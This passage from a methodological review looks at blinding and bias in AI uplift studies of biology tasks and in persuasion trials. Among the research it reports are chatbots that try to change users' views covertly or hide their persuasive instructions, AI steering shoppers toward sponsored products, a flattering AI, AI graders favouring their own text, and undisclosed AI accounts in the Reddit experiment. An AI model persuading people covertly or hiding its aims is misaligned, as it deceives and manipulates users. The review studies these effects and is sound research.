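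Expectations could also have affected how readily people started. Participants with AI began more of the tasks than the control arm and, on one task, first requested materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Either quick but unreliable answers from the chatbot or extra confidence from simply having one would produce this pattern, and the two explanations can't be separated in this trial.

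Contamination was probably minor. Four of the 76 control participants reported using AI during the study, two once and two occasionally, and excluding them did not change any conclusions. Another seven did not say whether they had used it. Even if all 11 had used AI as freely as the AI arm, a true benefit of 15 percentage points would still have appeared as about 13.

METR (2026), in a post about lessons from the trial, argues that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Its main reason for suspecting an underestimate is that people may need longer to learn to use the models well. For example, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them work out what had gone wrong.

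### A later look at the same records

The models' mistakes may also explain the weak result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The reanalysis covered one task that began with choosing the right components on a computer, where a language model should have been especially useful.

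The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials as having requested the correct ones. But many had requested several components that included the correct ones. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another 4 used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from mid-2025 models may partly explain the low uplift, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

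The reanalysis also shows a limit of blinding. Assessors who don't know which arm they are grading will apply a measure evenly, even if it counts the wrong thing. The recoded figures above cover only the AI arm. They help explain how that arm failed, but a new estimate of uplift would require recoding the control arm's work in the same detail.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Scale AI, which provides data and testing for AI developers, worked with SecureBio on a study in which 57 novices tackled eight sets of biology problems that could be solved at a computer. They had up to 13 hours for the longest set. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

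The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. The benefit is still large, and AI raised scores on seven of the eight sets.

Participants knew when they had AI, and the researchers warn that participants' expectations could have biased the estimate. Several features of the design could have increased or reduced this bias.

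Ten participants without a science background did many tasks each, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. Because each person worked under both conditions, differences in ability largely cancel out. But a fixed order isn't random, and anyone who knows the current condition also knows the next one. Participants took their next task from whichever problem set had the fewest completed tasks, which limited their ability to save easy problems for the no-AI condition, but they could still rush through a no-AI task to reach the next one with AI. The other 47 participants, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, usually did a single task under a randomly assigned condition.

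The researchers encouraged people in the AI condition to use AI, which could have suggested to them what result the study was meant to show. Any resulting overuse probably raised scores, because participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. People given the same tools without encouragement might benefit less.

Most of the people who did the written tasks were staff who worked in person for hourly pay, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat by using AI in the control condition. It also gave them little reason to persist with a problem that seemed hopeless without AI. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who compare a model with people to report how they motivated those people, because a poorly motivated group can produce an artificially low baseline and make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the Scale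 AI and SecureBio study, control scores stayed roughly flat as people spent more time on a problem, while scores with AI usually rose. Control participants may have stopped trying, or they may have been unable to find the answer.

To limit the influence of staff, the researchers hid the answers from those who collected the data, except for two problem sets that were already public, and showed them no results until data collection had ended. Staff could not have hinted at the hidden answers, but they may still have known which condition each participant was in.

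### Why blinding alone can't explain the different results

For comparison with the 4.16, the laboratory trial's main result is an odds ratio of about 0.8. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.02, calculated from the published counts and interval). It would be tempting to give more weight to the laboratory trial because it blinded so many people, and to put the larger effect down to weaker methods. But the studies were alike in the respects that matter most for this explanation:

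| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Did participants know their condition? | Yes | Yes |
| What decided success? | Mostly instruments and fixed thresholds | Mostly answer keys |
| What did the work require? | Hands-on skill as well as knowledge | Knowledge, reasoning and code |
| What counted as success? | Completing three linked tasks | Answering individual problems |

Participants knew their condition in both studies, so this knowledge alone can't explain why only one study found a benefit. It would have to have affected participants very differently, for instance by making control participants work harder in the laboratory and give up at the computer. This is possible because pay differed between the studies, with laboratory participants receiving a bonus for completing the protocol. But no measurement in either study shows a difference in effort that large.

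Graders' or analysts' knowledge of the conditions is an even less likely explanation. A multiple-choice answer gets the same mark whoever applies the answer key, so hiding the conditions from graders would have changed little.

In the computer-based study, participants with AI averaged 0.78 on one coding task, and those without it averaged 0.17. On a long virology problem, the averages were 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. Participants in both tasks had science or engineering backgrounds, and all of them knew whether they had AI. If knowing this were enough to produce a large benefit, the benefit should have appeared in both tasks. The researchers think the virology result differed because they gave everyone the key research paper, which removed much of the need to search. The comparison is imperfect because some models refused to help with the virology problem and the researchers accidentally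 left out part of the instructions.

The simplest explanation for most of the gap is that the models could answer many of the written problems by themselves. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 without human help, compared with 0.25 for novices who had AI. A novice who feels more confident still lacks the facts needed to answer, and is unlikely to guess the correct combination of several statements. In the laboratory, participants also had to handle equipment and keep cells alive, and both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

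The 4.16 could still be biased. Lower effort in the control condition could have inflated it. A tipping-point analysis can show how much lower that effort would have to be to account for the whole result.

### Smaller trials and developers' own tests

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers do not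 treat them as statistical evidence.

The paper doesn't state who was blinded, but the expert who helped stuck participants could not have been, because the expert sometimes suggested how to write another prompt and so knew that the participant had AI. If the expert gave slightly better help to one group, the difference would affect the results, even though a machine tested the final product. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the help makes the control group's success rate unreliable. They recommend clear rules for when observers may step in, several observers who take notes independently, and outcomes that depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion, such as a measured yield instead of a note that the yield looked high.

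Earlier trials relied more on opinion, because participants produced written answers or plans instead of laboratory results. *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students had either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. Average accuracy scores, on a 10-point scale, were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams write attack plans with or without a language model. Experts scored the plans for viability, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

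In both cases, participants knew whether they had a language model, and the results depended on how experts judged written work. Bias among the graders could therefore have mattered much more than in a trial scored by instruments. In OpenAI's trial, an average shift of half a point in the grades would have been larger than the effect measured among students.

AI developers have also run trials before releasing models. The Scale AI and SecureBio paper notes that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. The result contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The paper also criticizes earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude 4 trial as a valuable test that may be less useful if outsiders can't examine its methods.

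The reporting standard asks developers for details that would help outsiders assess the grading. If people grade the work, developers should report how many graders there were, their qualifications and employers, how the developer recruited them, what instructions they had and how closely they agreed. If a model grades it, developers should report whether they compared its marks with those of people or another model. High agreement suggests that grading is consistent but doesn't rule out bias, because graders who all know which plans came from the AI arm can agree on marks that are too high.

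### How much unblinded assessors change results

Medical researchers judge this risk by asking whether the people assessing the outcome knew who had received the treatment and, if so, whether that knowledge could have influenced their assessment. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) sets out both questions and tests whether language models can apply them. When patients rate their own pain, they are the assessors, so a trial that doesn't blind patients can't blind its assessors. The same is true when participants in an AI trial rate their confidence or say how much the AI helped them.

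The best estimates of observer bias come from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, combined 21 such trials with yes-or-no outcomes. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), meaning that unblinded assessors reported larger benefits.

Suppose that blinded graders in an AI trial would pass 50% of the plans in each arm, so AI has no effect. If unblinded graders multiplied the odds of failure in the AI arm by 0.64, those odds would fall from 1 to 0.64. The failure rate would be 0.64 ÷ 1.64 = 39%, and the pass rate 61%. The trial would show an uplift of 11 percentage points, entirely because the graders were unblinded.

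In a 2013 companion study, Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked at outcomes measured on a scale, such as symptom severity. In 16 trials, unblinded assessors reported effects 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). If the scores for laboratory plans had a standard deviation of 15 points, a bias of that size would add about 3.5 points to the uplift.

These comparisons are persuasive because both kinds of assessor judged the same patients, so differences between trials can't explain the results. But researchers may be more likely to use two sets of assessors when they already suspect bias, which could make these trials unusual. The MetaBLIND study by Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials of the same treatments and found no average difference when assessors of subjective outcomes were unblinded (ratio 1.01). This method covers more trials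 but is less able to separate the effect of blinding from the effects of other trial features.

The figures also may not transfer to AI trials. Medical assessors often hope that a new treatment works, while a grader of AI-assisted writing may admire it, distrust it or consider it cheating. The bias could be similar in size but favor the control group, so researchers can't correct an unblinded AI trial by subtracting 0.23 standard deviations from its result.

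### Whether graders recognize AI-assisted work

Removing names and shuffling the order hides the assignment only if the work itself doesn't reveal it. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to contain step-by-step lists, and they used linking words such as "therefore" more often. The researchers suggest that many answers contained text written by a model. The AI annotators that analysed the answers had not been told the condition, but they could have inferred it from these differences. This matters little for the accuracy scores that came from answer keys, but more for findings such as higher confidence and gratitude in the AI condition, which depended on how the annotators interpreted the writing.

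People vary greatly in how well they recognize AI writing. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted answers written entirely by AI to exams at a British university. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of these answers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether each of 300 articles came from a person or an AI. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article.

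The different tasks probably explain much of the contrast. The university markers were grading as usual, while the readers in the other study were looking for AI. Graders in an uplift trial fall between the two, because they know some participants had AI even if nobody asks them to identify it. Participants also often mix their own writing with a model's, which makes AI use harder to recognize. Neither experiment tested mixed work, so neither gives a recognition rate that applies directly to an uplift trial.

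AI graders can also recognize AI writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could distinguish their own text from other text better than chance, and that models that were better at this favoured their own text more strongly. An uplift trial that gives participants a model and grades their work with the same model could therefore favour the AI arm, even if nobody tells the grader about the arms.

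*Everything but the Software* (2026) describes a software development experiment that faced a similar problem. The researchers labeled the work with random codes and shuffled it before an AI judge saw it. They acknowledge that patterns in the results could still suggest which condition had produced them, and that the judge belonged to the same family as one of the models that had done the work. The judge scored everything twice, but the researchers note that repeated scores from one model can't show whether a different model would agree.

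Recognition matters only to the extent that graders act on it. Suppose graders add m points to any plan they believe involved AI, where m is negative if they take points off. If they believe this about a share a of the plans from the AI arm and a share c of the plans from the control arm, the bias in the measured uplift is:

bias = m × (a − c)

If graders take 4 points off each plan they suspect was written with AI, and they suspect 75% of the AI arm's plans and 25% of the control arm's, the measured uplift will be 2 points too low. If they suspect AI equally often in both arms, the bias is zero, however strong their prejudice. The difference between the two rates of suspicion, a − c, is the simple blinding index that Petroff and colleagues proposed for participants' guesses. Researchers can estimate it by asking graders, after they have finished marking, which plans they thought involved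 AI. To estimate the deduction, m, they could give a separate group of graders the same plans with randomly chosen labels, "written with AI" or "written without AI", and compare the marks.

Researchers can also make AI-assisted work harder to recognize. They could ask all participants to fill in a fixed form with short answers, or have someone who doesn't grade the work rewrite every plan in the same style. Rewriting could correct mistakes or remove details that deserve marks, however. A checklist of specific facts and steps avoids this risk by leaving graders less room to reward style. Kelly and colleagues recommend applying the same rubric to work done with and without AI, but if that rubric rewards length or neat structure, graders will give the AI arm extra points even if they don't know which plans involved AI.

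## Persuasion trials

Participants in coding and biology trials use the AI themselves, so they almost certainly notice it. In a persuasion trial, the AI tries to change the participant's opinion by presenting arguments in a chat or a written message, and researchers measure whether the opinion changes. Because a person could have written the same words, researchers can hide the source, and participants' guesses about it help show whether the blinding worked.

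Participants in these trials may know three different things, each of which could affect the result:

| What participants may know | How it could change the result | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Their partner is an AI | They may distrust it, or find it easier to give way to a machine | Hide the source, or randomly assign a label |
| The study is about persuasion | They may resist, or report the change they think the researchers want | Describe the study vaguely, or randomly disclose the aim |
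| Which model or strategy they face | The model's reputation may make them more or less receptive | Use one interface and leave out the name |

A trial can hide any of these facts while revealing the others. For example, all participants might know they are talking to an AI without knowing that it has instructions to change their minds.

### Debates with an unknown opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 900 people in the US debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly chosen side for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, political affiliation and similar details. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, then said whether they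 thought their opponent was a human or an AI.

About 75% of people who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI. Among people who debated a human, 52.0% were right (95% interval 47.3% to 56.7%), no better than chance, and the other 48% thought they had debated an AI. The simple blinding index described earlier is the difference between the 75% and the 48%, or 27 percentage points, so the opponent's identity was only partly hidden from participants.

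Participants may have suspected human opponents of being AIs so often because of the instructions. Salvi and colleagues told participants that their goal was to persuade, not to work out whether their opponent was a human or an AI. This discouraged them from trying to identify the opponent, but it also made them aware that it could be an AI.

GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had personal details about the participant. The odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent were then 81% higher than in debates between humans without such details (95% interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 22% higher (95% interval −16% to 77%).

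Participants' guesses also correlated with their change of opinion. Those who thought they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of greater agreement than those who thought they had debated a human (interval 3% to 83%).

### Why the guesses can't show what belief does

Salvi and colleagues warn against concluding that people are more easily persuaded by an AI because, as in drug trials, the outcome can influence participants' guesses about what they were assigned. Someone who has just lost an argument may decide that only an AI could have argued so well.

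Suppose 100 people each have a debate and 40 of them change their minds, regardless of who they think the opponent is. Afterwards, 70% of the persuaded people guess "AI", compared with 50% of the others. So 28 persuaded and 30 unpersuaded people guess "AI", and 12 persuaded and 30 unpersuaded people guess "human". The persuaded share is 48% among those who guess "AI" and 29% among those who guess "human", even though beliefs about the opponent had no effect on persuasion.

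When the researchers also added the guesses to their statistical model, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal details fell only from 81% to 70%. They concluded that perceptions of the opponent could not explain the advantage. That is probably right, but the adjustment is weak support for it, because if good arguments make people both agree and guess "AI", adjusting for the guess removes some of the arguments' effect.

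As a rough calculation, suppose the whole correlation were causal, so that believing one's opponent was an AI multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.37. The share of people who believed this was 27 percentage points higher in the GPT-4 debates than in the human ones, so belief would multiply the odds there by about 1.37^0.27 = 1.09. The top of the interval, 1.83, would give 1.18, which is still well below the measured 1.81. However, the correlation could understate the effect of belief, for instance if people who distrust AI are quick both to suspect that their opponent is an AI and to reject its arguments.

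Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal details avoids much of this problem, because the opponent was an AI in both cases and wrote in much the same style. However, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) made the result less certain, raising the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. The corrected advantage from personal details was 49%, with an interval from −3% to 128%.

### How often people recognize an AI

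The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by chatting with it, provides many more detection rates. In 1,023 games, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat with a human and a machine side by side for five minutes and pick the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang, and 36% of the time when it was not. They picked GPT-4o, also without a role, 21% of the time.

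Other tests have produced a wide range of results:

- *Who are you?* (2026) cites an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when it was a bot.
- *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish test of 36 games in which 17 final judgments were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the true success rate among people who decide could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.
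- In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in four-member group chats were right 72% of the time. They had to pick out exactly which members were human, so random guessing would have succeeded only 12.5% of the time. The AIs wrote much longer messages than the humans.
- In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time.

These rates don't transfer directly to persuasion trials. A judge in a Turing test spends the whole conversation looking for signs of a machine, and can ask strange questions or tell the model to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen found that these two tactics worked best, though few judges used them. A trial participant debating school uniforms has less reason to try either, so an AI could more easily go unnoticed. But models in Turing tests are meant to pass as human, while a persuasive model usually writes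 polished paragraphs full of facts, which may reveal that it is an AI.

Researchers need to ask participants in each persuasion trial what they believed the source was. In one recent trial with an unlabeled chatbot, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI. In another, the researchers presented the chatbot as an "expert", and only 21% of participants wrote that they suspected an AI. In both trials, the researchers also randomly assigned what participants were told about the source.

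### Randomly assigning the label

If researchers randomly assign the labels that tell people the source, earlier persuasion can't have influenced which label each person got. Any difference in average opinion between the groups is then an effect of the label, and it approximates the effect of belief about the source if people believe what they read.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another was told that a human policy expert wrote it, and a third saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

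Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels by having 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some participants saw no label, some saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and some saw both the notice and the bot's actual instructions. The instructions specified the position the bot would argue for and required it to persuade with facts without revealing that goal.

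The next table shows how each label changed the shift in opinion, in points out of 100. The third row's interval is converted from the published 90% interval.

| Comparison | People who thought the source was an AI | Difference in persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues, AI label against human label | 95% against at most 11% | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 |
| Gallegos and colleagues, AI label against no label | 95% against 31% | 0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
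| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label against no label | 98–99% in both | 0.1 | −2.4 to 2.5 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label plus instructions against AI label alone | 98–99% in both | −6.8 | −9.3 to −4.4 |

The first row is the best evidence on belief because the labels changed what nearly everyone thought. It rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. A loss of 2.9 points would be about 30% of the message's average effect, so the paper's title is more definite than its data justify. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who didn't believe their label, the estimated penalty for the AI label grew to 1.8 points (interval −3.7 to 0.1). This excluded 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

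The third row provides almost no information about belief, because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the unlabeled group remembered a label they had never seen. The result can help regulators decide whether to require such labels, but it can't show how people would have reacted to the same arguments from someone they thought was human.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) came closer to that comparison in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Some participants read that they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" labels (p > 0.25).

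The researchers also report a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two models predict the data. It was about 518,000 in favour of a model in which neither the introduction nor the bot's conversational style mattered. The rival model had six extra terms, including interactions with the type of belief, so if each contributed equally, the factor would be only about 9 per term. The paper's main text gives no interval for the effect of the introduction, so readers can't tell how large an effect is compatible with the data.

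Many participants also doubted that the "expert" was human. In their final comments, 45% of that group described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and 34% wrote too little to tell. If that 34% were divided like the rest, about 68% of the group believed the expert was human. If this belief had a true effect of 3 points, the trial would then show a difference of only 2. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference when they excluded participants who had detected the AI, but they acknowledge that selecting people by what they noticed during the experiment can introduce bias. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5% against 42.7%), although counting dropouts as unpersuaded did not change the conclusion.

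### Studies that find a penalty for AI

Some researchers have found that people respond less well to text labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. It also cites a study in which people disliked vaccine messages with an AI label, and another in which the label made little difference when the message suited the reader's personality. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants strongly preferred comments labeled as human-written.

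Most of these studies asked people what they thought of a message, not whether it changed their minds. Gallegos and colleagues point out that the two can differ. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI that flattered its users. Stronger warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the AI but not its influence on them. A basic notice that it was an AI changed neither their trust nor their other perceptions.

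There is some evidence that AI labels reduce actual persuasion too. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which AI-written corrections of false claims persuaded people more when they were told a human expert had written them. Among older participants in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the AI label reduced persuasion by 3.1 points relative to the human label (interval −5.8 to −0.5). Age was one of five characteristics tested, and the result was only just significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.044), so it needs further testing.

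People's reactions to a label may also depend on what they think the rest of the study contains. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Labeling a profile as AI-written lowered trust in it only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. A trial that shows each person both labels could therefore find a drop in trust that a trial showing only one label would miss.

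Participants also check labels against what they read. In *Label Over Logic?*, some people who saw a human label suspected AI because the comments seemed too polished, and some who saw an AI label suspected a human because of typos.

### When the AI gives itself away

Label experiments help to interpret trials that hide the source from participants but don't ask them about it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The researchers call the experiments single-blind because they didn't tell participants whether their partner was human or AI.

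The researchers also chose not to ask participants whether they thought their partner was an AI. Most participants had several conversations, and the question could have affected the later ones, but asking only after each person's last conversation would avoid this. Participants did rate how human-like their partner seemed, which could have raised the same suspicion, though less directly.

Many participants probably recognized the AI, which sent replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. But beliefs about the source probably don't explain the AI's success. In the first experiment, it shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (interval 3.1 to 6.1). Gallegos and colleagues' interval for the effect of believing that the source is an AI runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.8. If that range also applies to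 conversations, belief could account for at most a small part of the AI's lead, and may have reduced it, even if everyone recognized the AI.

A later experiment slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters'. Participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, which left it no more persuasive than coached debaters (difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The changes also cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and the researchers attribute the smaller effect to this loss of information. The label experiments support that explanation, since seeming more human should not have reduced the AI's effect by anything close to 4 points.

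Long waits may also have affected who finished. In the first two experiments, people matched with human persuaders were more likely to drop out before the final question. The researchers checked whether this changed the result using *Lee bounds*, a method that removes either the most persuaded or the least persuaded people from the arm with fewer dropouts until both arms have kept the same share of participants. The AI remained more persuasive in both cases.

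### Knowing that someone wants to persuade you

Showing participants the bot's instructions had a much larger effect than telling them it was an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and only 6.3 when people had also read the instructions. The instructions revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Participants may have reacted more to the dishonesty than to the attempt to persuade them.

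A trial that tells participants its chatbot is meant to persuade them may measure much less persuasion than one that doesn't. The lower figure is the relevant one for a campaign that openly uses a persuasive bot, and the higher one for a regulator worried about hidden influence. Researchers need to report exactly what participants read about the chatbot's purpose, because saying only that they knew it was an AI leaves this out.

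Two studies kept the aim hidden in more realistic settings. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes experiments in which 2,012 people shopped with an AI that sometimes steered them toward sponsored products, mostly without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a trial in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the bot covertly argued against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation at the end shifted them by 0.36.

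The open conversation was about basic income from start to finish, while the hidden campaign had to wait for a suitable opening and then argue cautiously, so the tenfold difference doesn't measure how much people try to please researchers. It does show that an effect found in a paid survey conversation can differ greatly from the effect of the same technology in everyday use.

People's opinion of a model can also affect how persuasive it is. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing against an economic misconception when people had been randomly assigned to read that it was politically biased. Researchers who compare Grok with ChatGPT and show participants the models' names could therefore mistake a difference in political reputation for a difference in skill.

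### Control conversations and the wish to please

Most large persuasion trials measure the same opinion before and after a conversation. A participant who has just heard ten minutes of arguments for a policy can easily tell which answer would count as success. If some people change their answer to be helpful, the trial will overstate persuasion.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest set of such experiments, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers informed participants in the consent form that they might talk to an AI, so the trial was open-label with respect to the source. The control group had no persuasive conversation. In the 2026 experiments, control participants instead chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject.

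A neutral chat is a useful control because it gives both groups time with a chat partner and the same opportunity to become bored, friendly or tired. It does little about the wish to please, though, since only the treated participants have heard which way their views are supposed to move. If each of them adds 3 points out of politeness, the difference between the groups will be 3 points too large.

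Comparisons between persuasive conditions are safer because a bias that affects both equally cancels out. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models and persuasion strategies. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. If politeness added 3 points to both, the true effects would be 7.6 and 5.3, but the difference would still be 2.3. People who know only that they may talk to "an AI model" also have little basis for distinguishing strategies. The errors would not cancel if fact-filled arguments made the researchers' aim more obvious, or if people felt more obliged to reward a bot that seemed to have worked hard.

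Researchers have offered several other reasons to think that politeness is not the main cause:

Part of the AI's persuasive effect lasted. One month after the first 2025 experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the 2026 trials, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3) after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by people saying what researchers want to hear. This argument is convincing for the part that lasted, but it can't show whether the other 11 points were real changes that faded or polite answers that people had no reason to repeat.

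In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Donating costs participants money, unlike moving a slider, but they may still give a few pence to look generous.

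*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a trial of a chatbot meant to reduce hostility between political parties. It cites evidence that experimental results stay largely the same when researchers tell participants what they are studying. Paying participants to give the expected answer doesn't reliably change the results either. The paper acknowledges that some bias may remain and treats its immediate results as upper bounds on lasting change.

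Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, in which revealing the bot's purpose halved its effect, doesn't necessarily contradict this last point. Participants learned what the campaign's bot was trying to do, not what the researchers hoped to find, and people can resist a campaign while still wanting to help a scientist. The result is also evidence against a strong wish to please. If participants had mainly been trying to give the desired answer, the group that read the bot's instructions would have known what that answer was and should have moved further. Some may have done so while a larger number resisted, so the experiment doesn't rule the problem out.

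### Hiding an AI from people who never agreed to take part

Researchers at the University of Zurich studied hidden AI persuasion in a realistic setting, r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", the forum's award for changing someone's view. That is about eight deltas per hundred comments.

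The forum's users had not consented, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. iAfrica reports that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and that the instructions to the models falsely stated that users had given informed consent. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's top lawyer called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment". The university then said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the research was done.

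The case for not warning participants about AI is that people may already meet hidden AI accounts online, and a warning would change the behavior under study. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, 48% mistook human opponents for AI, which suggests that participants become suspicious when they know an AI is possible. A trial that asks for consent in the usual way therefore cannot fully reproduce the trust of an unsuspecting forum user.

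The objections are stronger. Unlike participants in a laboratory trial of a sham tool, the forum users hadn't agreed to be in a study. They couldn't decline, withdraw or protect themselves, and the researchers were deliberately trying to change their opinions. The harm also extends beyond the people who received a comment, because everyone in the forum now has reason to doubt that the others are human.

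The draft paper on the experiment reported that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This isn't a blinding check, because nobody asked the users what they thought, and a user who suspects a bot may ignore it. The draft also estimated that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, but this didn't compare randomly assigned groups, because human users choose which posts to answer.

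Researchers can get much of the same information with consent. Salvi and colleagues recruited people for a debate study, told them that their opponent might be an AI, asked them at the end to guess whether it was, and then told them the answer. The eight-week chatbot trial recruited people to use the platform and openly used an AI, but did not tell them it would try to persuade them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. A trial in the EU that conceals its AI may therefore need legal advice as well as an ethics review.

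## Estimating the bias after a trial

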